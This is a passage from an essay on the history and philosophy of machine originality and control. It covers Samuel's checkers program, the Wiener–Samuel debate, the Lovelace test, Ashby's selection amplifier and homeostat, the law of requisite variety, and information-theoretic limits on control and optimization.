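Samuel's program did beat him, but he was no expert, and its reputation soon exceeded its strength. According to University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM described Robert Nealey, whom the program beat in 1962, as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey had not yet won the state title, and he lost after giving the program a king for nothing. Analysis by Chinook, a much later program, showed that Samuel's program then made a serious mistake, which Nealey failed to exploit. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the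 program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* reports that experienced players said the program lacked any sustained strategy.

Even so, the program counts against three of the four readings. It outplayed Samuel and arrived at weights he had not foreseen. If those weights amount to knowledge, it also knew something about checkers that he didn't, which was how good or bad each of his features was. The design reading holds up better, because Samuel wrote every feature and the procedure for choosing among them.

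### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, thought the program refuted the dictum. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejects the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. It argues that machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them dangerous as well as effective. His main evidence was that, after ten to twenty hours of play (slightly longer than Samuel's own figure), checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them. He granted that the programs' list of factors might be rigid, but thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they settled on.

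Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "Wiener to the contrary", he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*). He allowed an exception for the occasional malfunction, as a longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* shows. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer laid down.

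Samuel objected to Wiener's argument, although his own program was Wiener's best evidence, but the two men hardly disagreed about the program itself. Samuel never denied that it beat him. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports his explanation that the program's memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Wiener conceded that we may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour we could never understand. He worried that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it, just as a driver may react too late to keep a car from hitting a wall.

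Wiener therefore had the performance and foresight readings in mind, and he was right that both are false. Samuel was defending something closer to the design reading, together with a claim about the will. Each could have accepted most of what the other said, but they would still have disagreed about how much there was to fear. Samuel's principle, even if true, is not a reason to feel safe, because a machine can follow its programmer's instructions exactly and still do something the programmer would badly have wanted to prevent. Wiener's example was a bottle factory whose program tells it to maximise production, and which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy.

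Samuel's claim is also ambiguous, because "put in" leaves open who supplied the input. When the program learned from games against people, their moves affected its weights too. Wiener later wrote that a learning machine of this kind takes on part of its playing personality from its opponent. Samuel was right if he meant only that the output depends on the program and everything that reaches it, but the same is true of a pupil who has overtaken a teacher. If he meant that everything in the output came from the programmer, the opponents' influence is a counterexample.

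Samuel thought that people were different from machines. He wrote that to deny his view, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and our actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd, but some of his colleagues readily accepted the second. Burck describes the view of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, that a person is exactly as determinate as a computer, with genes supplying the program at birth and experience supplying the rest. On that view, Samuel's argument against originality in machines also rules it out in people. Turing's reply about teachers and seeds had already led to the same conclusion.

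Neither side gave way. In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He much preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the only danger in machines was that they would embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

### Can a creator lose to its creature?

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gave the problem a religious form. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he created. If God is all-powerful and all-knowing, the contest is a sham. Wiener asked whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature.

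Wiener answered that a limited creator can, and that Samuel had done so. He accepted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he denied that Samuel had explicitly foreseen all its new habits, because Samuel should then have beaten it easily.

This inference works for Samuel's program, which made mistakes that a forewarned opponent could exploit, but it would not work for a machine that plays perfectly. Someone who had memorised all of Thompson's table would foresee every move that a machine using it could make, and would still lose from a lost position. Wiener himself held that a game is significant because its players do not have a complete theory of it. He thought noughts and crosses uninteresting for this reason, and supposed that God would find chess equally dull.

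Wiener says that Samuel was able to beat the program again after further instruction and practice. Burck, writing the year the book came out, says that the program "now consistently beats him". Perhaps it had improved in the meantime. Either way, both could learn from the games, and the lead could change hands.

### The Lovelace test

Samuel allowed one possible exception to his view, which was that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In 1959 he had set aside the approach of starting with a randomly connected network and training it by reward and punishment, because the networks engineers could then build were far too small. Today's neural networks are much closer to that approach than to his list of 38 features. Their makers choose an architecture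 and a training procedure, and training sets billions of weights that nobody chose individually.

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test that seems made for such machines, though they wrote before networks of this size existed. They wanted a test that a machine could not pass by trickery, as they thought it could pass Turing's test of conversation, and they took Lovelace's demand for origination as their standard. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

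1. It produces some output.
2. The output is not a fluke of faulty hardware, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

Samuel's program would fail. He could have printed out the sixteen weights and shown why it preferred one move to another.

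Whether a large neural network passes depends on what counts as an explanation. Its designers have every weight, so they can repeat the arithmetic behind any output. If that is an explanation, the network fails, but so does every other program. The computer scientist Mark Riedl made roughly this complaint in 2014, when he noted that anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. But nobody can learn from a list of several billion multiplications why a chatbot used one metaphor rather than another. If an explanation has to be something a person can grasp and use to predict what the network would do in a slightly different case, then designers often have none and their networks pass.

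But they pass too easily. Suppose a network always labels a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, and its makers have no idea why. It meets all three conditions, even though it has originated only a mistake. One could add a fourth condition, that the output must be good, but the third, that the makers can't explain the output, would still be a strange requirement. Historians can explain a good deal about how Darwin arrived at natural selection, including what he took from Malthus and from animal breeders, and nobody thinks this makes the idea any less his.

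A machine that passes the test can also fail it later without changing. McGrath and colleagues found familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which made some of its play easier to explain. If such work goes far enough, a move that passed the test in 2017 will fail it, though the network that played the move is the same. It would be very odd if later research could stop a machine from having originated something. The test measures how well designers understand what they have built, which would have interested Wiener but tells us little about origination.

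## How did Ashby argue that a machine can outplay its designer?

Ashby argued that a machine can outplay its designer if it learns from results the designer does not have. He presented the argument in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference in New York, one of a series of small meetings at which mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists and anthropologists discussed feedback and communication. Two months later, he addressed the question in a philosophy journal, in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (Ashby, 1952).

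### A chess-player that finds its own rules

Ashby left out machines that win only by calculating further ahead than their designers, as Shannon's would. His machine may look no further ahead than its designer does, so to outplay him it must be better at judging the resulting positions. This looks impossible, because a designer can't write down a better rule for judging positions than any he knows.

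Ashby proposed that the machine get its rules for choosing chess moves from a random source, such as a Geiger counter, instead of from its designer. One rule might be to value knights above bishops, and another to value pawns on white squares. Most would be useless, but the machine keeps a rule if it wins with it and breaks the rule up if it loses. After enough games, most of the surviving rules tend to win, and the designer need not have thought of any of them.

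He had been working towards this for some months. Ashby (1951), in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, noted that "positive" cleverness may be only what is left after nonsense is eliminated, and that eliminating wrong moves at chess may eliminate too much. Good rules could be eliminated in the same way, since a player who follows a good rule can still lose for unrelated reasons.

According to the conference transcript, two engineers objected. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on predicting the paths of aircraft, doubted that randomness could add "one iota of information". Jerome Wiesner of MIT said the machine could do just as well by going through the possible rules systematically.

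Both were right, but neither point defeats the argument. The information about which rules are good comes from the wins and losses, at no more than one bit a game if draws are impossible. The clicks of a Geiger counter carry none of it, because they are independent of chess. They are useful because nobody can accuse the designer of having secretly chosen them. A fixed list would work equally well, provided the designer had not put the good rules near the top.

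Ashby seems to have kept thinking about Wiesner's point. In journal summaries written after the trip, he compared random and systematic searching, and in one of them he said that a supposedly systematic search over more than 10¹⁵ possibilities is random for the portion searched. Presumably he meant that nobody can finish so long a list, so the searcher sees only the part that comes first, and that part is no better than a random sample unless the order reflects some knowledge of where the good rules are.

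At the conference, Ashby accepted a plainer version of his question, which was whether the machine can gather statistics faster than its maker. One win is very weak evidence for a rule of play. A player needs roughly 400 games to tell a rule that wins 55 per cent of the time from one that wins half. Someone who plays one game every evening would take more than a year to test a single rule, while a fast machine with enough opponents might do it in a day.

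This version also weakens Ashby's original restriction. He did not let the machine win by working faster during a game, but he let it work faster between games. Given several lifetimes, the designer could have collected the same statistics, just as Shannon's designer could have carried out the program by hand. But Shannon's designer needed only the program, while Ashby's would have to play games whose results, at least against human opponents, do not follow from anything the designer wrote.

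### The stoker and the sieve

Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby extended the argument from chess to any problem too hard for people, particularly social and economic ones. He pointed out that intelligence tests found few people with scores above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought waiting for a cleverer person was as misguided as it would have been for the Romans to breed stronger slaves. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but he may control a thousand horsepower. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million. The number means very little, since an IQ mostly measures how someone ranks among other people, but it illustrates his goal of a device that takes in a little intelligence and gives out a lot.

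Ashby used "intelligence" to mean appropriate selection, which is picking what serves a goal from a set of possibilities, better than chance. He thought people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, because new ideas are easy to produce. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will supply any number of them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of fifty letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Ashby calculated that if each molecule in the air spelled out binary digits by turning left or right at each collision, the molecules in one cubic centimetre would spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may write it too, but is just as likely to write that the sum is 2. With some training in mathematics, the child stops writing the wrong versions, and so becomes less productive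 but more selective.

The example is right about production, but it shows how long selection can take. Someone who checked a million of these sequences every second would take about 300 million years, on average, to find the equation.

Ashby then considered his unnamed critic's objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He found this plausible enough to need a careful answer, and he based that answer on the comparison with the medieval engineer. The engineer was right that levers and pulleys give out no more work than a man puts in, but today one man can keep every wheel in a factory turning by shoveling coal into a furnace.

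The stoker does this without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because the work happens in two stages that each obey the law. His muscles supply the energy that lifts the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal supplies the energy that makes the steam and turns the wheels. The two amounts of energy can differ enormously, because the coal's energy doesn't come from the energy that lifted it.

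Ashby proposed to do the same with selection. The designer uses a little of it to bring into action something that will do most of the selecting. A gardener who picks a sieve to separate stones from soil does not have to pick out the stones. The directors of a large firm do something similar when they appoint a personnel manager. Suppose the gardener chooses from eight sieves, which is a 3-bit selection, and has a barrow that holds ten thousand lumps. The sieve sorts all ten thousand by applying the same test to each. The results differ because the lumps differ in size, and the gardener need know nothing about their sizes.

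### The plumber's telephone number

Ashby gave a numerical example in which he needs to telephone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Both have selected Green, but from different sets. Because one bit led directly to 15.6, Ashby concluded that some amplification had occurred. He defined a true selection amplifier as a device that selects over a greater range than its designer covered in designing it.

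The other 14.6 bits came from the directory, as the measures of information from the first section show. An eavesdropper who knew that the call would go to Brown or Green, but had no directory, would have to consider all 50,000 numbers, which is 15.6 bits of uncertainty. Looking up both names in a directory would leave two numbers, or 1 bit, so the directory would supply 14.6 bits. Hearing Ashby say "Green" would supply the last one. Without a directory, the eavesdropper would learn nothing about the number from hearing "Green".

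So the missing bits were in the directory. This does not refute Ashby, who never suggested that the caller creates information. The caller controls an existing supply of information, as the stoker controls an existing supply of energy. But "amplifier" is slightly misleading, because it suggests that a small selection grows into a large one.

Another weakness of the example as a reply to the critic is that people compiled the directory. The best available reply to Hume's ship was to count everyone whose work went into the result as its maker, and someone who defends the dictum this way can count the telephone company too. Ashby needed a case in which other people did not do the selecting.

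### Selection by equilibrium

Suppose we want a society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income above £500 a year for every family. We can state this goal without any idea how to reach it. Ashby proposed connecting the economy to a machine that keeps altering it and can come to rest only when it receives the signal that all three conditions hold.

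When two systems affect each other, the pair can be at rest only if both systems are. Each therefore has what Ashby called a "power of veto" over the other's resting states. The economy might otherwise settle into mass unemployment, but the machine keeps disturbing it until it reaches a better resting state.

He also stated this as a theorem. The machine has a setting that determines how it acts on the economy. While the goal is unmet, the setting changes at every step, whatever the random source produces. Once the goal is met, the setting stays the same. According to the theorem, if the whole system settles into a permanent state, the goal is met in that state. This follows because the setting doesn't change in a permanent state, and it stops changing only when the goal is met. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will settle. If no organisation of society meets all three conditions,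 the machine will keep disturbing the economy for ever.

The critic might object that the machine supplies all the variation, so the variation comes from the designer. Ashby's answer was to connect the machine to a source of noise, such as a vacuum tube. The machine lets the noise through until the goal is met, then blocks it. He compared his designer to a mining engineer who has to raise ore from the bottom of a shaft. Rather than lifting the ore, the engineer couples it to a process that will happen naturally anyway, so that the ore has to rise as the process runs.

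This comparison is imperfect because coal supplies the energy that the stoker lacks, while noise supplies only variety, which is easy to get, as Ashby had just explained. The selection comes partly from the test that the designer built and partly from the economy, which responds well to some settings and badly to others. That response is the closest counterpart to the coal.

The veto also covers only what the designer thought to specify. A country with no inhabitants has no unemployment, crime or poor families, so the machine could settle on that outcome. Wiener's bottle factory had a similar fault.

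### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine that works this way, the homeostat, which he describes in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952). It consists of four electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet controls a current that its unit sends to the other three, and these currents push the other magnets. The goal is for all four magnets to stay near the centre. Some settings of the controls make the magnets resist being moved and return to the centre after a nudge, while others make them swing outwards faster and faster.

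When a magnet has swung about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch in that unit steps to its next position. This changes the strength and direction with which currents act on the magnet. If the new setting is no better, the switch steps again. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations (in a later paper, Ashby put the number at about 300,000). Ashby took the values for the settings from a published table of random numbers, so he had not worked out which combinations would be stable.

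In one trial with a single unit, he reversed a connection, which made the unit unstable, and the first new setting happened to cure it. When he reversed the connection again, the unit rejected three settings and kept the fourth. To explain why this matters, Ashby imagined an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons are the wrong way round. When the aeroplane rolls a little, an ordinary automatic pilot will roll it further, and will persist to the very end. A homeostat would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would set off its switches, and it would try new settings until one of them levelled the plane. (One would want to be flying fairly high.)

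Another trial counts directly against the foresight reading. After finishing the machine, Ashby tested it with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, which showed that the new combination depended on it.

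In *The Action of the Brain*, Greif (2018) compares the homeostat's random changes to variation in Darwin's theory, and the testing of those changes against the environment to natural selection. This process doesn't require special hardware. Greif quotes a 1946 letter in which Turing told Ashby that the computer he was working on could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them", because with suitable instructions it could in theory model any other machine. Samuel's checkers program, which revised its weights by trial, later did something similar on an ordinary computer.

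### How long would the search take?

A search that is guaranteed to find a solution is of little use if it takes longer than the age of the universe. Ashby thought this was the most serious objection to his method and spent the second half of the 1956 paper on it.

Ashby began with a rough estimate for chess. With ten pieces on each side and about six moves for each piece, he calculated that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. This figure is wrong because it is correct only if all ten pieces on a side move at once. In chess one piece moves at a time, so there are about 60 choices at each turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences of four turns, which the machine could test in 13 seconds. The error hardly weakens his argument, since he wanted to show how long a search could take, and in an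 economy many things do change at once.

He then gave several reasons why a search may take much less time than the worst case. One can search a model instead of the real thing. For example, Le Verrier and Adams located Neptune by calculation in a few months, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Laws and other known relations rule out many combinations in advance. Experience with similar problems also helps, though in Ashby's small worked example it only reduces the average number of trials from about 3.6 to 2.4.

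Continuity matters more, because if a small change to an aircraft usually makes a small change to its performance, a designer can follow the improvements without testing every possible aircraft. Chess is much less continuous, since moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. Ashby concluded that chess may be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, although he had made his case with a chess machine four years earlier.

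Settling a problem one component at a time shortens the search most. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values. If only complete combinations can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to try, which would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years at one a second. Testing a million every microsecond reduces this to about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby rightly described as practically no change. If each component can be settled separately, 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials are enough, and they take a little over a day at one a second. A bicycle lock with four numbered wheels has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 trials.

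Only some problems can be divided like this. Ashby asked, for example, how much coal an economy should produce relative to oil, how much it should invest in heavy industry, and how much more it should pay skilled workers than unskilled ones. These questions seem hard to separate, because wages affect the cost of coal and investment affects both. He hoped that many variables in an economy stay constant for a while, so that a large problem temporarily breaks up into smaller ones, but he admitted that nobody had explored this adequately. Shannon's work on switching circuits somewhat encouraged him. The number of parts needed to handle every conceivable switching function was absurdly high, but the functions engineers wanted turned out to be much simpler than most.

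Ashby also worked out the shortest possible search. One agent goes through the possibilities while another, who can recognise the solution, says "accept" or "reject". Each answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, as in the search for one card among 1,024, so the shortest search among N possibilities takes log₂ N answers. This is also the number of binary digits needed to write the solution down. For the problem with 1,000 components, it is about 6,644.

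Ashby called this bound reassuringly low, but it is reassuring only if something can answer questions of that kind. The person who answered questions about the cards already knew which card it was. Observing an economy shows what happened under the policy someone tried, but not which half of all possible policies contains the right one. Ashby claimed only that the lower bound can be reached in some cases, and that his method might therefore work.

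### How much did the homeostat amplify?

Ashby himself judged that the homeostat did not amplify anything. According to a 1952 journal summary on ashby.info, he noted that its "amplification factor is less than x1" and added that he was the first to point this out.

The summary does not give his calculation, but the rough reason is easy to see. Picking one combination out of 390,625 is an 18.6-bit selection, and the homeostat seldom needed to select that much because many combinations were stable. A unit that stops at the fourth setting it tries has made a selection of about 2 bits. Ashby must have made far more decisions than that when he chose and wired the parts.

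A larger machine might do better. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby estimated that an ordinary machine with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to make it stable, while a designer would have to specify only about six things for one that adjusts itself. But if all thousand variables affect one another, the machine has to test all its settings together, and the search may never end. Ashby was aware of this, and on the same page of the journal he noted that selection in stages can reduce the time from 2ᵖ to p. For p = 20, that is the difference between about a million trials and twenty.

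In a later entry, from 1955, Ashby wrote that briefing a deputy "calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself", according to ashby.info. This appears to contradict his example of amplification from the following year, in which directors appoint a personnel manager. The two are compatible if briefing means telling the deputy everything the job requires. The directors would save no effort if they had to tell the manager which applicants to hire. They save effort because the manager already knows something about hiring and can learn the rest by meeting the applicants. Similarly, a designer who specifies every good move gets a machine no better than himself, and gains only where the machine can find out what he did not specify.

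Accounts differ on where the extra intelligence comes from. Krippendorff writes in *Intelligence Amplification* that it enters through the choice of a criterion and the construction of the machine. People normally do both, so a defender of the dictum could accept this account. But it seems incomplete because it leaves out the results of the trials. Two identical chess machines with the same criterion would develop different rules if one played against beginners and the other against masters.

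Conant (1981) gives the better account in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, which reprints both of Ashby's papers in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He explains in his introduction that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer put in, if the designer has arranged for it to use information from its own experience. He concludes that the true designer of a machine is "its explicit designer, together with the environment". This is consistent with the causal principle, since everything in the machine still came from somewhere, but it contradicts the dictum, at least if "maker" means the person who built the machine.

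Conant's claim that an environment can act as a designer does not require the environment to have purposes. With the glass fibre attached, the homeostat settled into a combination of settings that worked only because of the fibre. Ashby had not thought of the fibre when he built the machine, and the fibre could not have set a switch on its own.

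## What limit did Ashby put in the designer's place?

Ashby held that a machine is limited by the information it receives and processes, whoever designed it. He stated this view in *What is an intelligent machine?*, which he presented at a computer conference in Los Angeles in May 1961. He set aside processes peculiar to living brains as neither intelligent nor stupid. That left the pursuit of goals, which he judged by appropriate selection. The information limit is his claim that a person or a machine can select better than chance only "as a consequence of information received and processed".

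If 1,024 cards lie face down, someone who knows nothing about them will find a particular card on the first try about once in 1,024 attempts. Anyone who finds it every time has got 10 bits of information from somewhere, perhaps by marking the cards. Neither their own cleverness nor a clever teacher's can substitute for that information.

Ashby held that even a so-called genius cannot escape the laws of information, according to Conant's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. In one of his aphorisms, Ashby defined a genius as someone who lets the public see the results and hides the work. He also thought that people compare brains with computers unfairly, because the tests usually draw on everyday surroundings, for which evolution and decades of learning have prepared the brain. A machine that starts from nothing looks stupid beside a person who has had far more information.

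This reply could protect the information limit from any evidence, because every brilliant guess could be attributed to unnoticed information, much as Descartes protected his principle by supposing that a fly must have some further cause. But we can count bits, unlike degrees of reality. An experimenter can shuffle the cards, seal the room and see whether anyone still finds the right one more often than expected by chance.

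### The law of requisite variety

Ashby found the limit by studying regulation, which means keeping something steady despite disturbances. Ashby (1953), in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, summed up his main result as "Only variation can force variation down" and concluded that an organism can control an environment that matches its own channel capacity, but no larger one. He called the result the law of requisite variety, where *variety* is the number of distinguishable states, or the logarithm of that number.

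Suppose any one of six disturbances can occur. A regulator detects which one has occurred and then makes one of two responses. The table gives the outcome of each combination.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q |
| 2 | q | p |
| 3 | r | s |
| 4 | s | r |
| 5 | t | u |
| 6 | u | t |

The regulator's goal is to make the outcome p every time. Response A achieves this for disturbance 1 and response B for disturbance 2, but disturbance 3 leads to r or s whatever the response. At best, the regulator can limit the outcomes to three, such as p, r and t.

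No rearrangement of the table would help, provided that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each outcome then appears at most twice in the whole table, once under each response, so it can take care of at most two disturbances. Six disturbances therefore leave at least three outcomes. As *Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of Ashby's own chapter on the law, puts it in general terms, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. In logarithms,

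V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Here that is 2.58 − 1 = 1.58 bits, the logarithm of three. The regulator would need six responses to reduce the outcomes to one.

The table treats all disturbances alike, though some may be much commoner than others. Entropy allows for this. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and O for the outcome. For any given response, each disturbance has its own outcome, so someone who knows the response is exactly as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance:

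H(O|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

Someone who does not know the response is at least as uncertain about the outcome, so

H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

Because I(D;R) cannot exceed H(R), it follows that H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R), which is Ashby's law with entropy in place of variety.

The version with mutual information is stricter and more useful for the question of intelligence. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between A and B has one bit of variety in its responses, but the coin is independent of the disturbance, so I(D;R) is zero and all six outcomes still occur. Ashby's slogan should therefore be read as requiring a regulator's responses to vary with the disturbance they are meant to cancel.

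Shannon had already proved a similar limit for messages. If an observer sees both a message and the garbled version that arrived, and sends corrections along a second channel, the amount of error they can remove depends on how much that channel can carry. A regulator is in much the same position as this observer, except that it corrects events rather than messages. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, wrote that he noticed the connection only after he had found his own law.

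Control can fail because the controller lacks information or because it cannot act on what it knows. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby's examples include a driver who cannot see clearly through a rain-covered windscreen and a ship whose rudder is stuck. The ship's helmsman may know exactly what to do, so the stuck rudder does not show that he lacks intelligence. The law covers action as well as information, but Ashby's 1961 statement mentions receiving and processing information and not acting on it, which seems right for a limit on intelligence.

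### When the law does not apply

The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column often fails. A well-insulated house stays at nearly the same temperature on a cold night and on a mild one, even if nobody touches the heating. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering, and argues that it conflicts with the idea that only variety can destroy variety. Its example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment with just two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

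The bacterium is a problem for the slogan but not for the theorem, because many different disturbances can lead to the same outcome even when the response stays the same. *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a version of the law that subtracts a further term, K, for this buffering. Variety also depends on the period over which it is counted. A bacterium that chooses between two actions ten times in a row can produce 1,024 different sequences, so its variety over a minute is much greater than at any moment.

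A more serious limitation is that low variety is not always good. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room at 350°F. The temperature hardly varies, so the thermostat is excellent by the entropy measure, but anyone in the room would die. For Ashby's purposes, one must separately specify which outcomes serve the goal.

### What a controller gains by looking

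In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, two engineers at MIT, proved a more general theorem, which allows for buffering. Their paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* compared a controller that measures the system before acting with one that acts without measuring it.

Their simplest case is like a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, with a single button that reverses it. Someone who wants the lamp off but cannot see it gains nothing by pressing the button, leaving it alone or tossing a coin to decide. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit. Someone who can see the lamp presses the button only if it is on, which reduces the uncertainty to zero.

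Now suppose that a sensor reports the state of the lamp but is wrong 11 per cent of the time, at random. The sensor supplies about half a bit of information. The best policy is to trust it, which leaves the lamp off 89 per cent of the time and on 11 per cent of the time. The entropy of that result is

0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) + 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) ≈ 0.5 bits.

Half a bit of information has removed half a bit of uncertainty, and half a bit remains. A more intelligent controller with the same button and sensor could not do better.

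Replacing the button with a switch that has a marked "off" position changes everything. Anyone can now make sure that the lamp is off without looking at it, so blind control removes the whole bit. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers both cases. Let X be the system's initial state, X′ its state after one action, and C the controller's choice of action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove. For the button, B is zero, and for the switch, it is 1 bit.

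The theorem has a short proof, along the lines of *Proof Explained*. Once we know which action the controller took, our uncertainty about the initial state is H(X|C) on average. The action then changes the system in a fixed way, as it would if a blind controller had chosen it, so it can remove at most B of that uncertainty. This leaves an average uncertainty of at least H(X|C) − B about the final state if we know the action. Not knowing the action can't lower that average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

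The theorem is most informative when the system's uncertainty grows by itself. In a chaotic system, small differences grow. If the range of possible positions doubles at every step whatever the controller does, each step adds one bit of uncertainty, and B is −1. Just to stop the uncertainty from growing, the controller has to measure at least one new bit at every step. Touchette and Lloyd worked out such a case for the logistic map, a standard example of chaos.

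The bound applies to a single action. A controller that acts repeatedly can gather more information before each action. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that other researchers have since extended the result from entropy to more general measures of cost. The paper also applies information theory to reducing the drag of turbulent flow along a wall.

### How much can one bit of observation do?

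Entropy measures how narrowly a controller confines the outcomes, but intelligence has more to do with how good they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that takes account of this. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the share that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. The agent's optimization power is

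log₂ (1/share).

If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits. If only one in a million is as good, it has exerted about 20 bits. Ashby's appropriate selection is very close to this measure, since both compare a result with what chance would produce.

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. He first conjectured that the answer was one, as it is for the lamp. He measured optimization by how much an onlooker could learn about the agent's randomly assigned goal from the outcome alone, rather than by Yudkowsky's ranking. An agent who cannot see the lamp cannot make it reflect the goal, but one who can see it can turn it on or off as the goal requires, which gives the onlooker one bit.

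Wentworth then found a counterexample with help from other people's attempts. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also gives the correct 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation allow a million bits of optimization.

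Suppose a one-bit password lets someone send a message of about a million bits. A guesser gets through half the time and so sends about half a million bits on average, and learning the password adds roughly another half a million. Since the message can be as long as one likes, dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, concluded that one bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization. Wentworth suspected that one bit can at most roughly double the amount of optimization, apart from a small extra term for cases like the lamp, where the amount goes from zero to one bit. His argument, which is plausible but not a full proof, was that an agent who lacks a bit can always guess it and will be right half the time.

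The password example does not refute Ashby, because the million bits came from the goal. To send one particular message out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the sender must already have that message, just as Ashby's secretary needed a telephone directory to turn "Green" into a number. The password supplied only 50 bits, which raised the chance of getting through from one in 2⁵⁰ to certainty. The example does show that a small amount of information can have a large effect.

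A theorem in Wentworth's *Do-Divergence* makes this precise. It compares an agent who looks before acting with one who takes the same mix of actions without looking. If looking makes success certain, and the same mix of actions would succeed blindly with probability q, then the agent's actions must carry at least log₂(1/q) bits about what it observed. For the password, q is 2⁻⁵⁰, so the agent needs 50 bits. For the lamp, q is ½, so it needs one. This follows from another form of the data-processing inequality. The results come from the agent's observations and actions, so anyone who can tell from the results whether the agent was looking could tell at least as well from its observations and actions.

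This is perhaps the best mathematical version of Ashby's claim about selection "better than chance". It applies to any goal, including a comfortable room, and it allows an outcome to repeat within a column.

The password example also shows why Touchette and Lloyd's theorem needs careful reading. Suppose the right password erases a store of a million random bits. Someone who knows it can remove a million bits of uncertainty, while a blind guesser removes almost none on average. This doesn't violate the theorem, because, as *Goal directed optimisation requires information* points out, B is the most that a blind controller could remove from any initial distribution. In one such distribution, the password is fixed in advance as whatever the blind controller will type, so B is a million bits and the theorem sets no useful limit here.

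### From selection to intelligence

These theorems support Ashby if intelligence is appropriate selection, but only by setting an upper limit. A security camera receives far more information in a second than a chess player does, but selects nothing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* says, "More information might be wasted". So we cannot use the information limit to determine which of two systems is more intelligent, even if we know how much each receives.

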